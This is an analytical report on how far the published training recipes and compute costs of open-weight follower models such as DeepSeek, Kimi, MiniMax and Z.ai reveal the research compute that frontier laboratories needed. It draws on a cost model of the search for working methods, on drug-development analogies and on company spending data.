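# What the recipes of open catch-up models show, and do not show, about building frontier AI

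## The question and the background it needs

Many developers of artificial intelligence let anyone download the weights of their models, the billions of trained numbers that make a model work. Some also publish an account of how they trained the model, called an open recipe. These models often score close to closed models that came out some months earlier. Customers can use a closed model only through its maker's own service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro as 93 days behind the proprietary models in early December 2026. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability months after another developer has shown it. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date.

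Readers often conclude that a closed model needed no more than the cheap recipe of an open model that scores nearly as well. The best-known case is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which put the training cost of its V3 model at about $5.6 million. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) equated that sum to one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Investors reasoned in much the same way after DeepSeek followed V3 with the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, they took the claim of cheap training as news about how many chips the industry would need, and Nvidia's shares lost 17% between 24 and 27 January. Other news also moved prices in those days, and Taboga does not present the fall as a measured effect of the release. The argument came back in July 2026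 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, reported that some observers saw the success of Chinese developers as weakening the rationale for America's spending on AI infrastructure. Yet K3 sold at roughly frontier prices and, as Taboga points out, came with no comparable claim about cost.

The conclusion conflates three things an outsider may want to know about the leading laboratory: which methods it used, what it had to discover before it could use them, and what it spent. A recipe can be decent evidence of the methods but poor evidence of the other two. It shows one way to reach the result, although the leader may have used another. It is much weaker evidence of what the leader had to discover, because it describes what its own developers kept, and they don't know what the leader tried and abandoned.

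A follower's spending shows the most that a developer with the same knowledge, data and tools would need to spend to reach the capability. The leader may have spent more, because it started earlier and had less of all three. But a follower with inefficient methods may also use more computing than the leader did.

### How developers train a model and count the computing

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction errors. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Mid-training is a newer, loosely defined term for continuing this process on a smaller, higher-quality dataset with a large share of mathematics, code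 or long documents. Developers often use it to increase the length of text that a model can handle at once.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns from examples of requests paired with good responses, written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers call these two stages post-training. According to the summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens before going through both stages.

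Training compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For pretraining, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights used for each token, and D is the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

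Dividing such a total by a chip's sustained speed in practice gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by a rental price gives dollars. Outsiders can therefore check a published figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own scaling formulas to estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek had reported. This makes the company's account of the run's size believable.

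The published figure covers only the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce the released model. Research compute is all the computing used to develop models, including experiments, the generation of synthetic data (training text that models write), failed and unreleased runs, and the final training run. A reader who takes a follower's published figure as the leader's research compute substitutes the follower's final run for the leader's, and a final run for all of research compute. Either substitution could be badly wrong even if the published figure is accurate.

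### What recipes disclose and what they leave out

Models described as "open" vary in how much their developers release. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include training data and code, such as the OLMo models from Ai2, the research institute where Lambert works. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, the families usually compared with closed models, are open-weight only. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

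The most detailed count is in *What Carries Forward?* by Islam and Zaman (2026). They checked the documents behind 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria, all about pretraining. The table lists some of these criteria and the number of releases that met each one.

| What the developer disclosed | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Releases with data and code (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | 27 | 14 |
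| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Methods of processing the data | 10 | 14 |
| Type and number of chips | 9 | 10 |
| Whether the model derives from another model | 8 | 9 |
| Code for training the model | 0 | 14 |
| Data described well enough to rebuild | 0 | 14 |
| Compute of the final training run | 0 | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

Some of the zeros reflect strict scoring. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 gives a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but fails the compute criterion because it does not explain how Meta arrived at the number. Still, an open-weight recipe typically names the training stages and gives the quantity of data, but leaves out what another team would need to repeat the work. Two of the low-scoring rows are directly relevant to this report. Most developers do not make clear whether their base model derives from another model, and none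 fully reports how far its training data overlap with the tests on which it publishes scores.

Disclosure has not been improving, either. Islam and Zaman gave DeepSeek's early models 6 points out of 24 and its later V4-Flash 3 points. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 describes the design in detail, but *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), notes that the company did not disclose the number or type of chips, the total number of training tokens, or the chip-hours of the main pretraining run. Outsiders therefore cannot even do the calculation above for K3.

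The largest omission from these reports is the work that failed. Before a final run, a laboratory tries out data mixtures, network designs and training settings on smaller models, and discards most of them. Some large runs break down midway, and some finished models disappoint and are never released. A negative result takes computing time just as a positive one does, and it can be as useful to the next team, which learns what to skip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges that its cost figure excludes prior research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs in which developers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. Fuller records, such as the training logbook that Meta released with its OPT model in 2022, are rare.

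*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series, scores thirteen AI companies on what they disclose. It has separate items for the compute used in the final training run and the compute used when research and development are included. Training data and training compute were among the subjects with the poorest disclosure. The index also found that companies that release their models' weights don't necessarily release much information about them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, perhaps the most prominent open developers of 2025, all ranked in the bottom half.

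### What a follower has that the leader lacked

An existence proof is the knowledge, from someone else's success, that a goal can be reached. After ten failed runs, the first laboratory to attempt something cannot tell whether the whole idea is wrong. A follower can rule that out, which gives it a reason to keep going, or to defend the budget to its backers, that the leader did not have. A follower may also learn more than feasibility from the leader's product, since its speed, its price and the form of its answers narrow the range of methods that could have produced it. The follower's FLOP count does not include any of this help.

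Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The outputs may be final answers, worked solutions or, where the developer has full access to the teacher, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The student's training compute excludes the compute used to build the teacher, which may be far larger. The teacher may be a rival's model or a larger model of the developer's own. Its ownership matters here because a follower that trains on the outputs of the leader's model benefits from the leader's spending.

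Benchmark targeting means choosing data, training tasks or settings to raise scores on known tests. It can be innocent, since a team that wants a good programming model will train it on programming problems, and can see from the tests in the leader's announcement which problems people care about. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes every benchmark as the product of a particular era, and a follower usually arrives when the tests of its era have been public for some time. The whole inference depends on the two models being about equally capable, and targeting undermines that premise. If the follower matches the leader on the published tests but falls short elsewhere, its recipe is for a less capable model.

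### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Discussions of "algorithmic progress" often mix two rates. One is catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. If the least training compute needed to reach a given level was 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 10²⁴ the next, catch-up progress at that level was tenfold. Anyone with release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute can calculate it, at least roughly.

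Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the highest capability reachable with a given amount of compute. Researchers often express it through effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If new methods make a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP as good as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have been with the old ones, the gain is tenfold. Measuring that gain directly would require the larger run with the old methods, which nobody has carried out, so researchers usually have to extrapolate from smaller models.

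The two rates would agree if every improvement saved the same proportion of compute at every scale and if followers had no outside help. Neither condition can be assumed. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the advantage of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Followers also benefit from existence proofs, distillation from a stronger model and benchmark targeting, which do little for a laboratory at the frontier because it has no stronger model to learn from. On the other hand, if extra compute brings ever smaller returns at the frontier, better methods may matter more there than they do further back. A steep fall in the compute needed to match last year's capabilities therefore does not show how much compute next year's will require.

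### "Open" and "follower" are different properties

Both open and closed developers follow others, but most of the evidence comes from open ones because they publish. Among closed laboratories, Google and Anthropic released reasoning models within about half a year of OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Like DeepSeek, they knew from o1 that such a model could be built, and they perhaps had better information. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley custom in which employees of competing companies trade technical secrets with friends after work. Open developers also follow one another. Chinese laboratories build on each other's published work, and *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the American open-weight models of October 2026 compete with Chinese ones released months earlier.

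Open developers sometimes innovate first. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* credits DeepSeek-V3 with pioneering a way to spread work evenly among the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model without the usual penalty term in the training objective. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website presents K3 as built on two of the company's own designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. A developer can therefore lead in efficiency with a model that follows others in capability. When the savings come from a new method, the low cost is a real achievement, but it is a poor guide to what the earlier laboratory needed, because that laboratory had to work without the method unless it had discovered it and not disclosed it.

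## Theory: why finding a method costs more than repeating it

A follower can avoid many of the failed trials that a leader pays for. A simple cost model with invented numbers illustrates the possible savings.

### A model of the search

Suppose a laboratory wants to reach a capability that no model has shown. It has 20 candidate methods, at most one of which works, and no reason to try one before another. It can test a method in a pilot, a small training run that costs $10 million and always shows correctly whether the method works. If a pilot succeeds, the laboratory spends $50 million on the final training run. These figures are illustrative.

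If one of the methods is sure to work and is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, the laboratory needs (1 + 20) / 2 = 10.5 pilots on average. It can expect to spend $105 million on pilots and $155 million in all.

A pioneer has no such assurance. Suppose the chance that any of the 20 methods works is 0.3. With probability 0.3 the laboratory needs 10.5 pilots on average, and with probability 0.7 it runs all 20 for nothing. That makes 17.15 pilots per attempt, or $171.5 million. Ten laboratories that each pursued a separate idea of this kind would together spend about $1.7 billion on pilots, and on average three of them would succeed. The expected pilot cost per success is therefore:

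(0.3 × 10.5 + 0.7 × 20) × $10M / 0.3 ≈ $572M

Now suppose a follower starts after the leader has succeeded. It knows that some method works, and clues from the leader's product narrow its list of candidate methods to five. It expects to run (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 pilots, which cost $30 million in total.

| Who pays | Expected pilots | Pilot spending | With the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader that succeeded | 10.5 | $105M | $155M |
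| Everyone who tried, per success | 57.2 | $572M | $622M |
| A follower that knows only that some method works | 10.5 | $105M | $155M |
| A follower with a list of five | 3 | $30M | $80M |

A successful leader spent $105 million on pilots. The expected cost of success across all who tried was $572 million, which no company's accounts show because most of it was spent by laboratories with nothing to announce. The smaller figure shows what a particular leader paid, but budgeting for a capability that nobody has reached requires the larger one. A published figure of $50 million for the follower's final run does not measure either cost.

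An existence proof cuts the expected cost from $572 million to $105 million, even if it gives no clue to the method. A follower with the full list of 20 still expects to run 10.5 pilots, but it no longer risks paying for 20 and finding nothing. It also has better reason to persist. After ten failed pilots, the pioneer's estimate that any method works has fallen from 30% to about 18%, and its next pilot has less than a 2% chance of success. A follower's next pilot would have a 10% chance. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories realize that they can achieve the same thing and then pour effort into it.

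The existence proof is worth more the more doubtful the goal looked beforehand. The expected pilot cost per success is about $127 million if there is a 0.9 chance that some method works, and about $1.9 billion if the chance is 0.1. A laboratory that trains a larger model by a familiar method probably faces the better odds. The odds for the first reasoning models may have been closer to 0.1, though outsiders can't know how likely success looked to OpenAI at the time.

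Clues can also mislead. According to research on how companies copy one another, reviewed in *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026), imitation saves experiments, but complex practices are hard to transfer because an observer cannot tell which parts caused the success. A borrowed part may not fit the rest of the borrower's set-up. In the search model, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the working method is missing from the follower's list of five. If it is missing, the follower has to go on to the other 15 candidates and needs 13 pilots on average. This possibility raises the follower's expected number of pilots from three to five, and its expected pilot spending from $30 million to $50 million.

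### The same distinction in drug development

Drug companies face a search of this kind, and its costs are better known. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a new drug cost $172.7 million on average between 2000 and 2018, or $515.8 million including failed drugs. It calculates the higher figure by dividing the cost of each stage by the probability that a drug entering that stage reaches the market.

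Only 8.5% of drug candidates get from laboratory and animal studies to approval, but failures only triple the cost of developing a drug, because most candidates drop out before the large late trials, which cost the most. In the search model, every pilot costs the same, so an AI laboratory that can rule out bad ideas in very small experiments would pay less for its failures than the model implies. As in the model, failures raise the cost more when success is less likely. They raise it about sevenfold for cancer drugs, of which 4.1% succeed, and 2.3-fold for anti-infective drugs, of which 15.5% succeed.

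The drug industry has a recognized kind of follower, the "me-too" drug, which works in much the same way as a drug already in use. According to *Drug-development, dose-selection, rational combinations from bench-to-bedside*, the developer of a me-too drug starts with broadly accepted science, often takes the first chemical leads from someone else's patent application, and can measure success against the earlier drug. An AI follower has close equivalents, since it knows that the result is possible, has clues about how to reach it, and has known tests to measure itself against.

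Counting such followers makes the pioneers' odds look better than they were. About 4 in 100 preclinical programs produce a licensed drug. But after a first success, several companies often pursue the same biological target, and *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* estimates that the success rate per target may be only about 2 in 100. An average over AI projects would overstate the odds in the same way if it counted each follower's success as an independent discovery.

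Coming second doesn't always mean copying, however. *Timelines of translational science* notes that most recent follow-on drugs were in clinical trials at the same time as the first drug of their class, so their developers had begun before they could know the result. They may still have gained from a maturing field. Among 102 drugs approved in the US between 2010 and 2014, clinical trials took 11.5 years on average if they began before the underlying technology was established, and 8.5 years if they began afterwards. An AI laboratory that releases a capability a few months after the leader may likewise have paid for much of the search itself. If so, its costs are better evidence of the leader's costs than a pure imitator's would be.

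### Splitting an apparent efficiency gain

The search model deals with the cost of discovery. A separate difficulty arises when outsiders compare final runs. Suppose a follower matches a leader's test scores with a tenth of the training compute. The apparent saving is roughly a product of three factors:

apparent saving = method × teacher × targeting

Method is the saving from better training techniques, teacher is the saving from distillation, and targeting is the part of the saving that exists only on the known tests. If the total saving is a factor of 10, with a factor of 3 from the teacher and 1.5 from targeting, method contributes 10 / (3 × 1.5), or about 2.2. The leader had no stronger model to learn from, so even with all the follower's techniques it could have cut its compute only by a factor of about 2.2.

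A tenfold gap is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI trained o1 with 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and spent relatively little compute on post-training.

The estimate for method depends heavily on the other two factors. If the teacher's contribution is between 2 and 5, and targeting's is between 1.2 and 2, method could contribute from 1, meaning no gain, to about 4.2. The factors can also overlap. A researcher who measures a teacher's benefit by scores on public tests may already be counting some of the benefit of targeting, especially if the teacher answered questions that resemble the tests. If the factor of 3 in the example already includes all of the targeting, dividing by 1.5 as well counts targeting twice, and method contributes 3.3.

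This remainder also includes the effect of anything the formula omits, such as the follower's own waste. If poor engineering doubled the compute that the follower used, its techniques were worth 4.4 rather than 2.2.

### Which way the bias runs

A follower's recipe understates the cost of discovery, but it can overstate the compute that the leader needed for its final run.

Some older models seem to show this. According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on algorithmic progress, DeepMind's closed model Gopher matched the later open models Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on the commonsense test HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of their compute. The commenter found no method in the Gopher paper that obviously explained the difference. An estimate of DeepMind's compute based on the open recipes would have been about ten times too high. But this is only one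 test, and Pythia was designed for studying how training works, not for getting the best score for the money. xAI, a closed latecomer, may be another case, since Epoch AI judges its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models to be probably inefficient for their size.

Scarce chips also distort the comparison. Many Chinese developers have trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market. It has the same peak speed but moves data more slowly to and from memory and between chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) therefore assumes that developers get only 15% to 35% of the H800's peak speed during pretraining. A run at 20% of peak takes twice as many chip-hours as the same run at 40%, although the FLOP count is identical. The dollars or chip-hours a follower uses can thus overstate what a leader with better chips needed, even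 when the follower's FLOP count does not.

A shortage of compute can also change the methods a laboratory uses. Epoch AI suggests that it pushes laboratories towards risky designs that might save a lot of compute, while a leader whose runs are many times larger has more to lose if a design fails. A recipe from a follower short of compute may therefore describe techniques that the leader never needed.

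Whether a follower's total is too high or too low an estimate therefore depends on the follower and on what is being estimated. Suppose the follower in the search model, with its list of five, trains so badly that its final run costs $200 million. Its total is then $230 million, which is more than the $155 million the successful leader spent but far less than the $622 million expected cost of a success.

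### What imitation costs in other industries

Economists have measured how much cheaper it is to copy than to invent. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first such study in 1981, using data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long (Mansfield 1984, in *R&D and Innovation*).

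Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the imitator's cost was below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's in about half of the cases, and about one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to develop. For such products, the innovator often had know-how that patents did not reveal, gained from long experience with related products. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the 48 products, so their figures are the innovating firms' own estimates.

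The 65% figure does not carry over directly to AI. It includes factories, equipment and the start of marketing, which imitators have to pay for just as innovators do. The sample also covers only products that innovators had brought to market. It leaves out the firms that tried and failed, so the figure misses most of the value of an existence proof. In the search model, the follower with fallible clues spends $100 million in total, about 65% of the leader's $155 million. The model's numbers are invented and the match is accidental, but they illustrate how a follower can cut the cost of the search by about half and still spend 65% as much as the leader overall.

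In the main later check, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research managers in about 130 industries what it would cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a share of the competitor's research and development cost. The category closest to a secret training method was a major new process without a patent. Managers typically put the cost of duplicating one at 51% to 100% in 104 of 127 industries, and the time at one to three years in 84 of 129. Because these percentages relate to research and development alone, they give little support to the idea that imitators save much more on research than Mansfield's total suggests. However, the question asked for the cost of having "a significant impact on the market", so some managers may have counted more than research.

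The managers also rated ways of learning about a rival's technology on a scale from 1 to 7. For processes, independent research averaged 4.76, the highest score, followed by publications and technical meetings at 4.07 and hiring the innovator's researchers at 4.02. In most industries, a follower apparently has to redo much of the work to understand it. In a group of 43 industries, however, hiring and conversations with the innovator's employees scored highest. The AI industry probably belongs in that group, because its employees often swap secrets after work. AI followers can also use the leader's product to generate training data, a channel those managers could not have rated.

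Most respondents thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. If the same is true of AI, open recipes come from the few followers able to succeed, and those that tried and failed have little to publish. A recipe would then also understate what an average follower would have to spend.

### Can spillovers make up for a tenfold compute gap?

A spillover occurs when one firm's research benefits others that did not pay for it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used changes in research tax incentives to isolate this effect among American firms. They found that the gross return to society from a firm's research was at least twice the firm's own return. Benefits that large might seem enough to let followers keep up with much richer leaders.

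Epoch AI argues that they probably aren't. It notes that many Chinese and open developers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. A new method that helps both sides equally leaves that gap unchanged, so spillovers narrow it only if they help the poorer side more. But researchers carry knowledge in both directions when they change jobs, and rich laboratories can read poor ones' papers. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would move on. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese followers, still spend more on experiments than on final runs, so spillovers have not spared them the expense of experimenting.

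The claim that knowledge flows both ways is strongest for published methods. A closed leader can read a follower's whole recipe, while the follower has to guess at the leader's. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which models how competitors improve on the best known solution to a problem, adds that those with direct access to that solution have a structural advantage because they can refine it in small steps. But proof that a capability is achievable passes only from whoever reached it first to those who come later. Epoch AI's conclusion is about competing at the frontier, so catching up to a fixed level could still be very cheap.

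Its evidence on the size of spillovers is weaker. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase, which is far beyond anything in the data, it would multiply the firm's value by about 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI concedes that market value is not compute efficiency, and the calculation is at most a hint that spillovers are well below tenfold. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research benefits society less, because these firms work more in technological niches. If that held in AI, less knowledge would flow from small laboratories to large ones than in the other direction, but it may not hold, since the small laboratories in question work on the same kind of model as the large ones.

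The point about experiments is weaker evidence than it seems, because a follower can avoid most of a leader's search and still spend more on experiments than on its final run, if that search was expensive enough. Shares of spending don't show how much more the follower would have spent on experiments without the leader's example. Denain and Wu compared these shares at three companies and consider them inconclusive on catch-up.

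The lag between followers and leaders provides another check. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between four and 14 months. If we assume, for illustration, that effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be 12 months behind. A seven-month lag corresponds to a shortfall of 10^(7/12), or about 3.8 times, so something has made up a factor of about 2.6. If effective compute grows only fivefold a year, that factor is about 3.9.

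These results fit Epoch AI's overall judgment that followers can narrow a tenfold gap but probably not close it. However, they do not show that spillovers are the cause. Epoch AI expects distillation to help more than copied methods, and benchmark targeting could shorten the measured lag without any gain in general capability. The computing gap may also be smaller than tenfold, since Epoch AI derives it largely from a comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and other Chinese developers may have more compute. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, attributes their closeness to loopholes in American export controls as well as to distillation. Chips obtained through such loopholes would shorten the lag by adding compute, even if discovering methods took no less of it.

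## Company accounts: what is spent outside the final training run

If a follower can skip much of the leader's search, final training runs should make up a larger share of its research compute than of the leader's. In the search model, the share is 32% for a successful leader and 63% for a follower with a list of five. Testing this on real companies requires knowing what a company spent on research compute over some period and what the final runs of the resulting models cost. Few companies publish these figures.

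Epoch AI has put the two figures together for OpenAI, which was at the frontier in 2024, and for two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai).

### How Epoch AI estimated the shares

MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and each had to issue a prospectus, a detailed account of its business for investors. Denain and Wu found in these documents that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. A company pays for a model's development some months before release, so they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, which for MiniMax are the models of 2025.

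They then estimated what the final runs cost, mostly from the FLOP counts in Epoch AI's database of models:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu used the H800's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for most models. They used utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. Across both ranges, the cost of the same run varies from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

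Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to carry this uncertainty through to the totals. Each time, they applied one utilization and one price to all the models, so errors in these two inputs do not cancel out across models. The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because the model spends much of the time writing out attempts, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5% to 20% for this stage in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would roughly triple the estimated cost of this stage.

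The OpenAI figures come from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed spending for the year of $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. They also listed $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the amount, bringing the total for training and research to $5 billion. Assuming three years would have given $6 billion. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections.

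OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Epoch AI had better evidence on the hardware for this model than on its FLOP count, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives about $390 million. For the reasoning models o1 and o3, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training used 1% to 30% as much compute as training their base models. An error about GPT-4.5 would therefore change OpenAI's share much more than an error about the reasoning models.

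| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | Jul 2024–Jun 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

All three companies spent most of their research compute budget outside final runs. Even if every final run had cost twice the estimate, final runs would account for only 45% of that spending at MiniMax and about 25% or less at the other two. Final runs take a larger share of FLOP than of dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If experiments achieve half the utilization of final runs, final runs that account for 10% of the spending perform about 18% of the calculation.

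### Do followers spend a larger share on final runs?

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai does not clearly fit it. MiniMax may also have had more outside help, since Anthropic accuses it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude. But MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, the video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that the model's final training run cost between $5 million and $51 million.

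Without the Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That interval includes the headline shares of all three companies. The 12.2% is a lower bound because Denain and Wu excluded the video models' final runs but still counted the experiments that went into them. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it also used 32.7% of the research compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%, still well above OpenAI's.

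The followers' total spending is uncertain too. In a separate breakdown of company expenses, Epoch AI lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for the twelve months ending on the same date. Epoch AI also lists $183 million for Z.ai in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's twelve-month total for the previous half-year. The two publications may define the spending differently. But if the twelve-month totals are too low, both followers' shares are too high, and the evidence for the prediction is even weaker.

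Z.ai's total is probably incomplete because it covers only fees to outside computing providers. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a newsletter's reading of the two prospectuses, notes that Z.ai's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 included computing hardware, which suggests it owns some machines. By 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud companies. MiniMax owns no training clusters, so its cloud bills should cover nearly all of its computing costs.

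Taken at face value, the shares show how far a follower's accounts could mislead someone about the leader. Suppose an outsider knew that OpenAI's final runs cost $480 million and assumed that OpenAI divided its spending as a follower does:

with MiniMax's share: $480M / 0.226 ≈ $2.1 billion

with Z.ai's share: $480M / 0.123 ≈ $3.9 billion

OpenAI spent about $5 billion, so the first estimate is too low by a factor of 2.4 and the second by a factor of 1.3. The interval for MiniMax without its video models gives estimates from $2.0 billion to $7.5 billion. The data therefore cannot rule out that a follower's share would give an estimate that is correct or too high.

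A much larger error comes from using the cost of a follower's final runs to estimate the leader's spending on research compute. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million, roughly 1/160 of what OpenAI spent on research compute. OpenAI's final runs cost 15 times as much as MiniMax's, and its research compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs. The two companies trained different kinds of models at different dates, so the fifteenfold difference doesn't measure efficiency. Even if MiniMax had copied OpenAI's final runs exactly, the cost of those runs would still be only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

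Z.ai could have gained a lot from the leaders even though its final run accounts for a low share of its spending. If outside help halves the cost of both the experiments and the final run, the share stays the same. Distillation could do this, since a good teacher model may reduce both the training a model needs and the number of ideas worth testing. Rapid growth also lowers the share, because a growing company is already paying for next year's larger models. The one-quarter lag corrects for only part of this.

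### DeepSeek's published costs

DeepSeek has issued no prospectus, but it has published unusually detailed figures on the chip-hours used for two models. Its V3 technical report covers the general model, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) adds the cost of turning V3 into the reasoning model R1. Both papers assume a rental price of $2 per H800-hour.

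| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero, a preliminary reasoning model | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
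| R1 itself | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The $294,000 covers only the additional training that turned V3's base model into R1. Including the cost of the base model brings the total to nearly $5.9 million. Most of the $294,000 went on R1-Zero, a preliminary model that took 69% of the chip-hours and that DeepSeek trained to see whether reinforcement learning alone could produce reasoning.

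The table also leaves out the research and trial runs that preceded V3. For R1, DeepSeek first tested its methods on a smaller model with older A100 chips, and the H800-hours do not include those experiments. Some computing can also be missing from both models' accounts. DeepSeek used an internal R1-series model to write some of the examples for V3's post-training, but the 5,000 hours for that stage do not include training that model.

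If final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute, as in Epoch AI's figures for three other companies, the $5.9 million for its final runs would correspond to a total of $26 million to $61 million. This is a rough extrapolation, but it is consistent with the hardware DeepSeek reported using. V3 ran on 2,048 chips for about 57 days. Renting those chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $36 million, and V3's run would account for 16% of that.

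Outsiders believe DeepSeek had much more hardware than this. SemiAnalysis (2025), a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 H800s would cost $175 million a year, and V3's run would be 3% of that.

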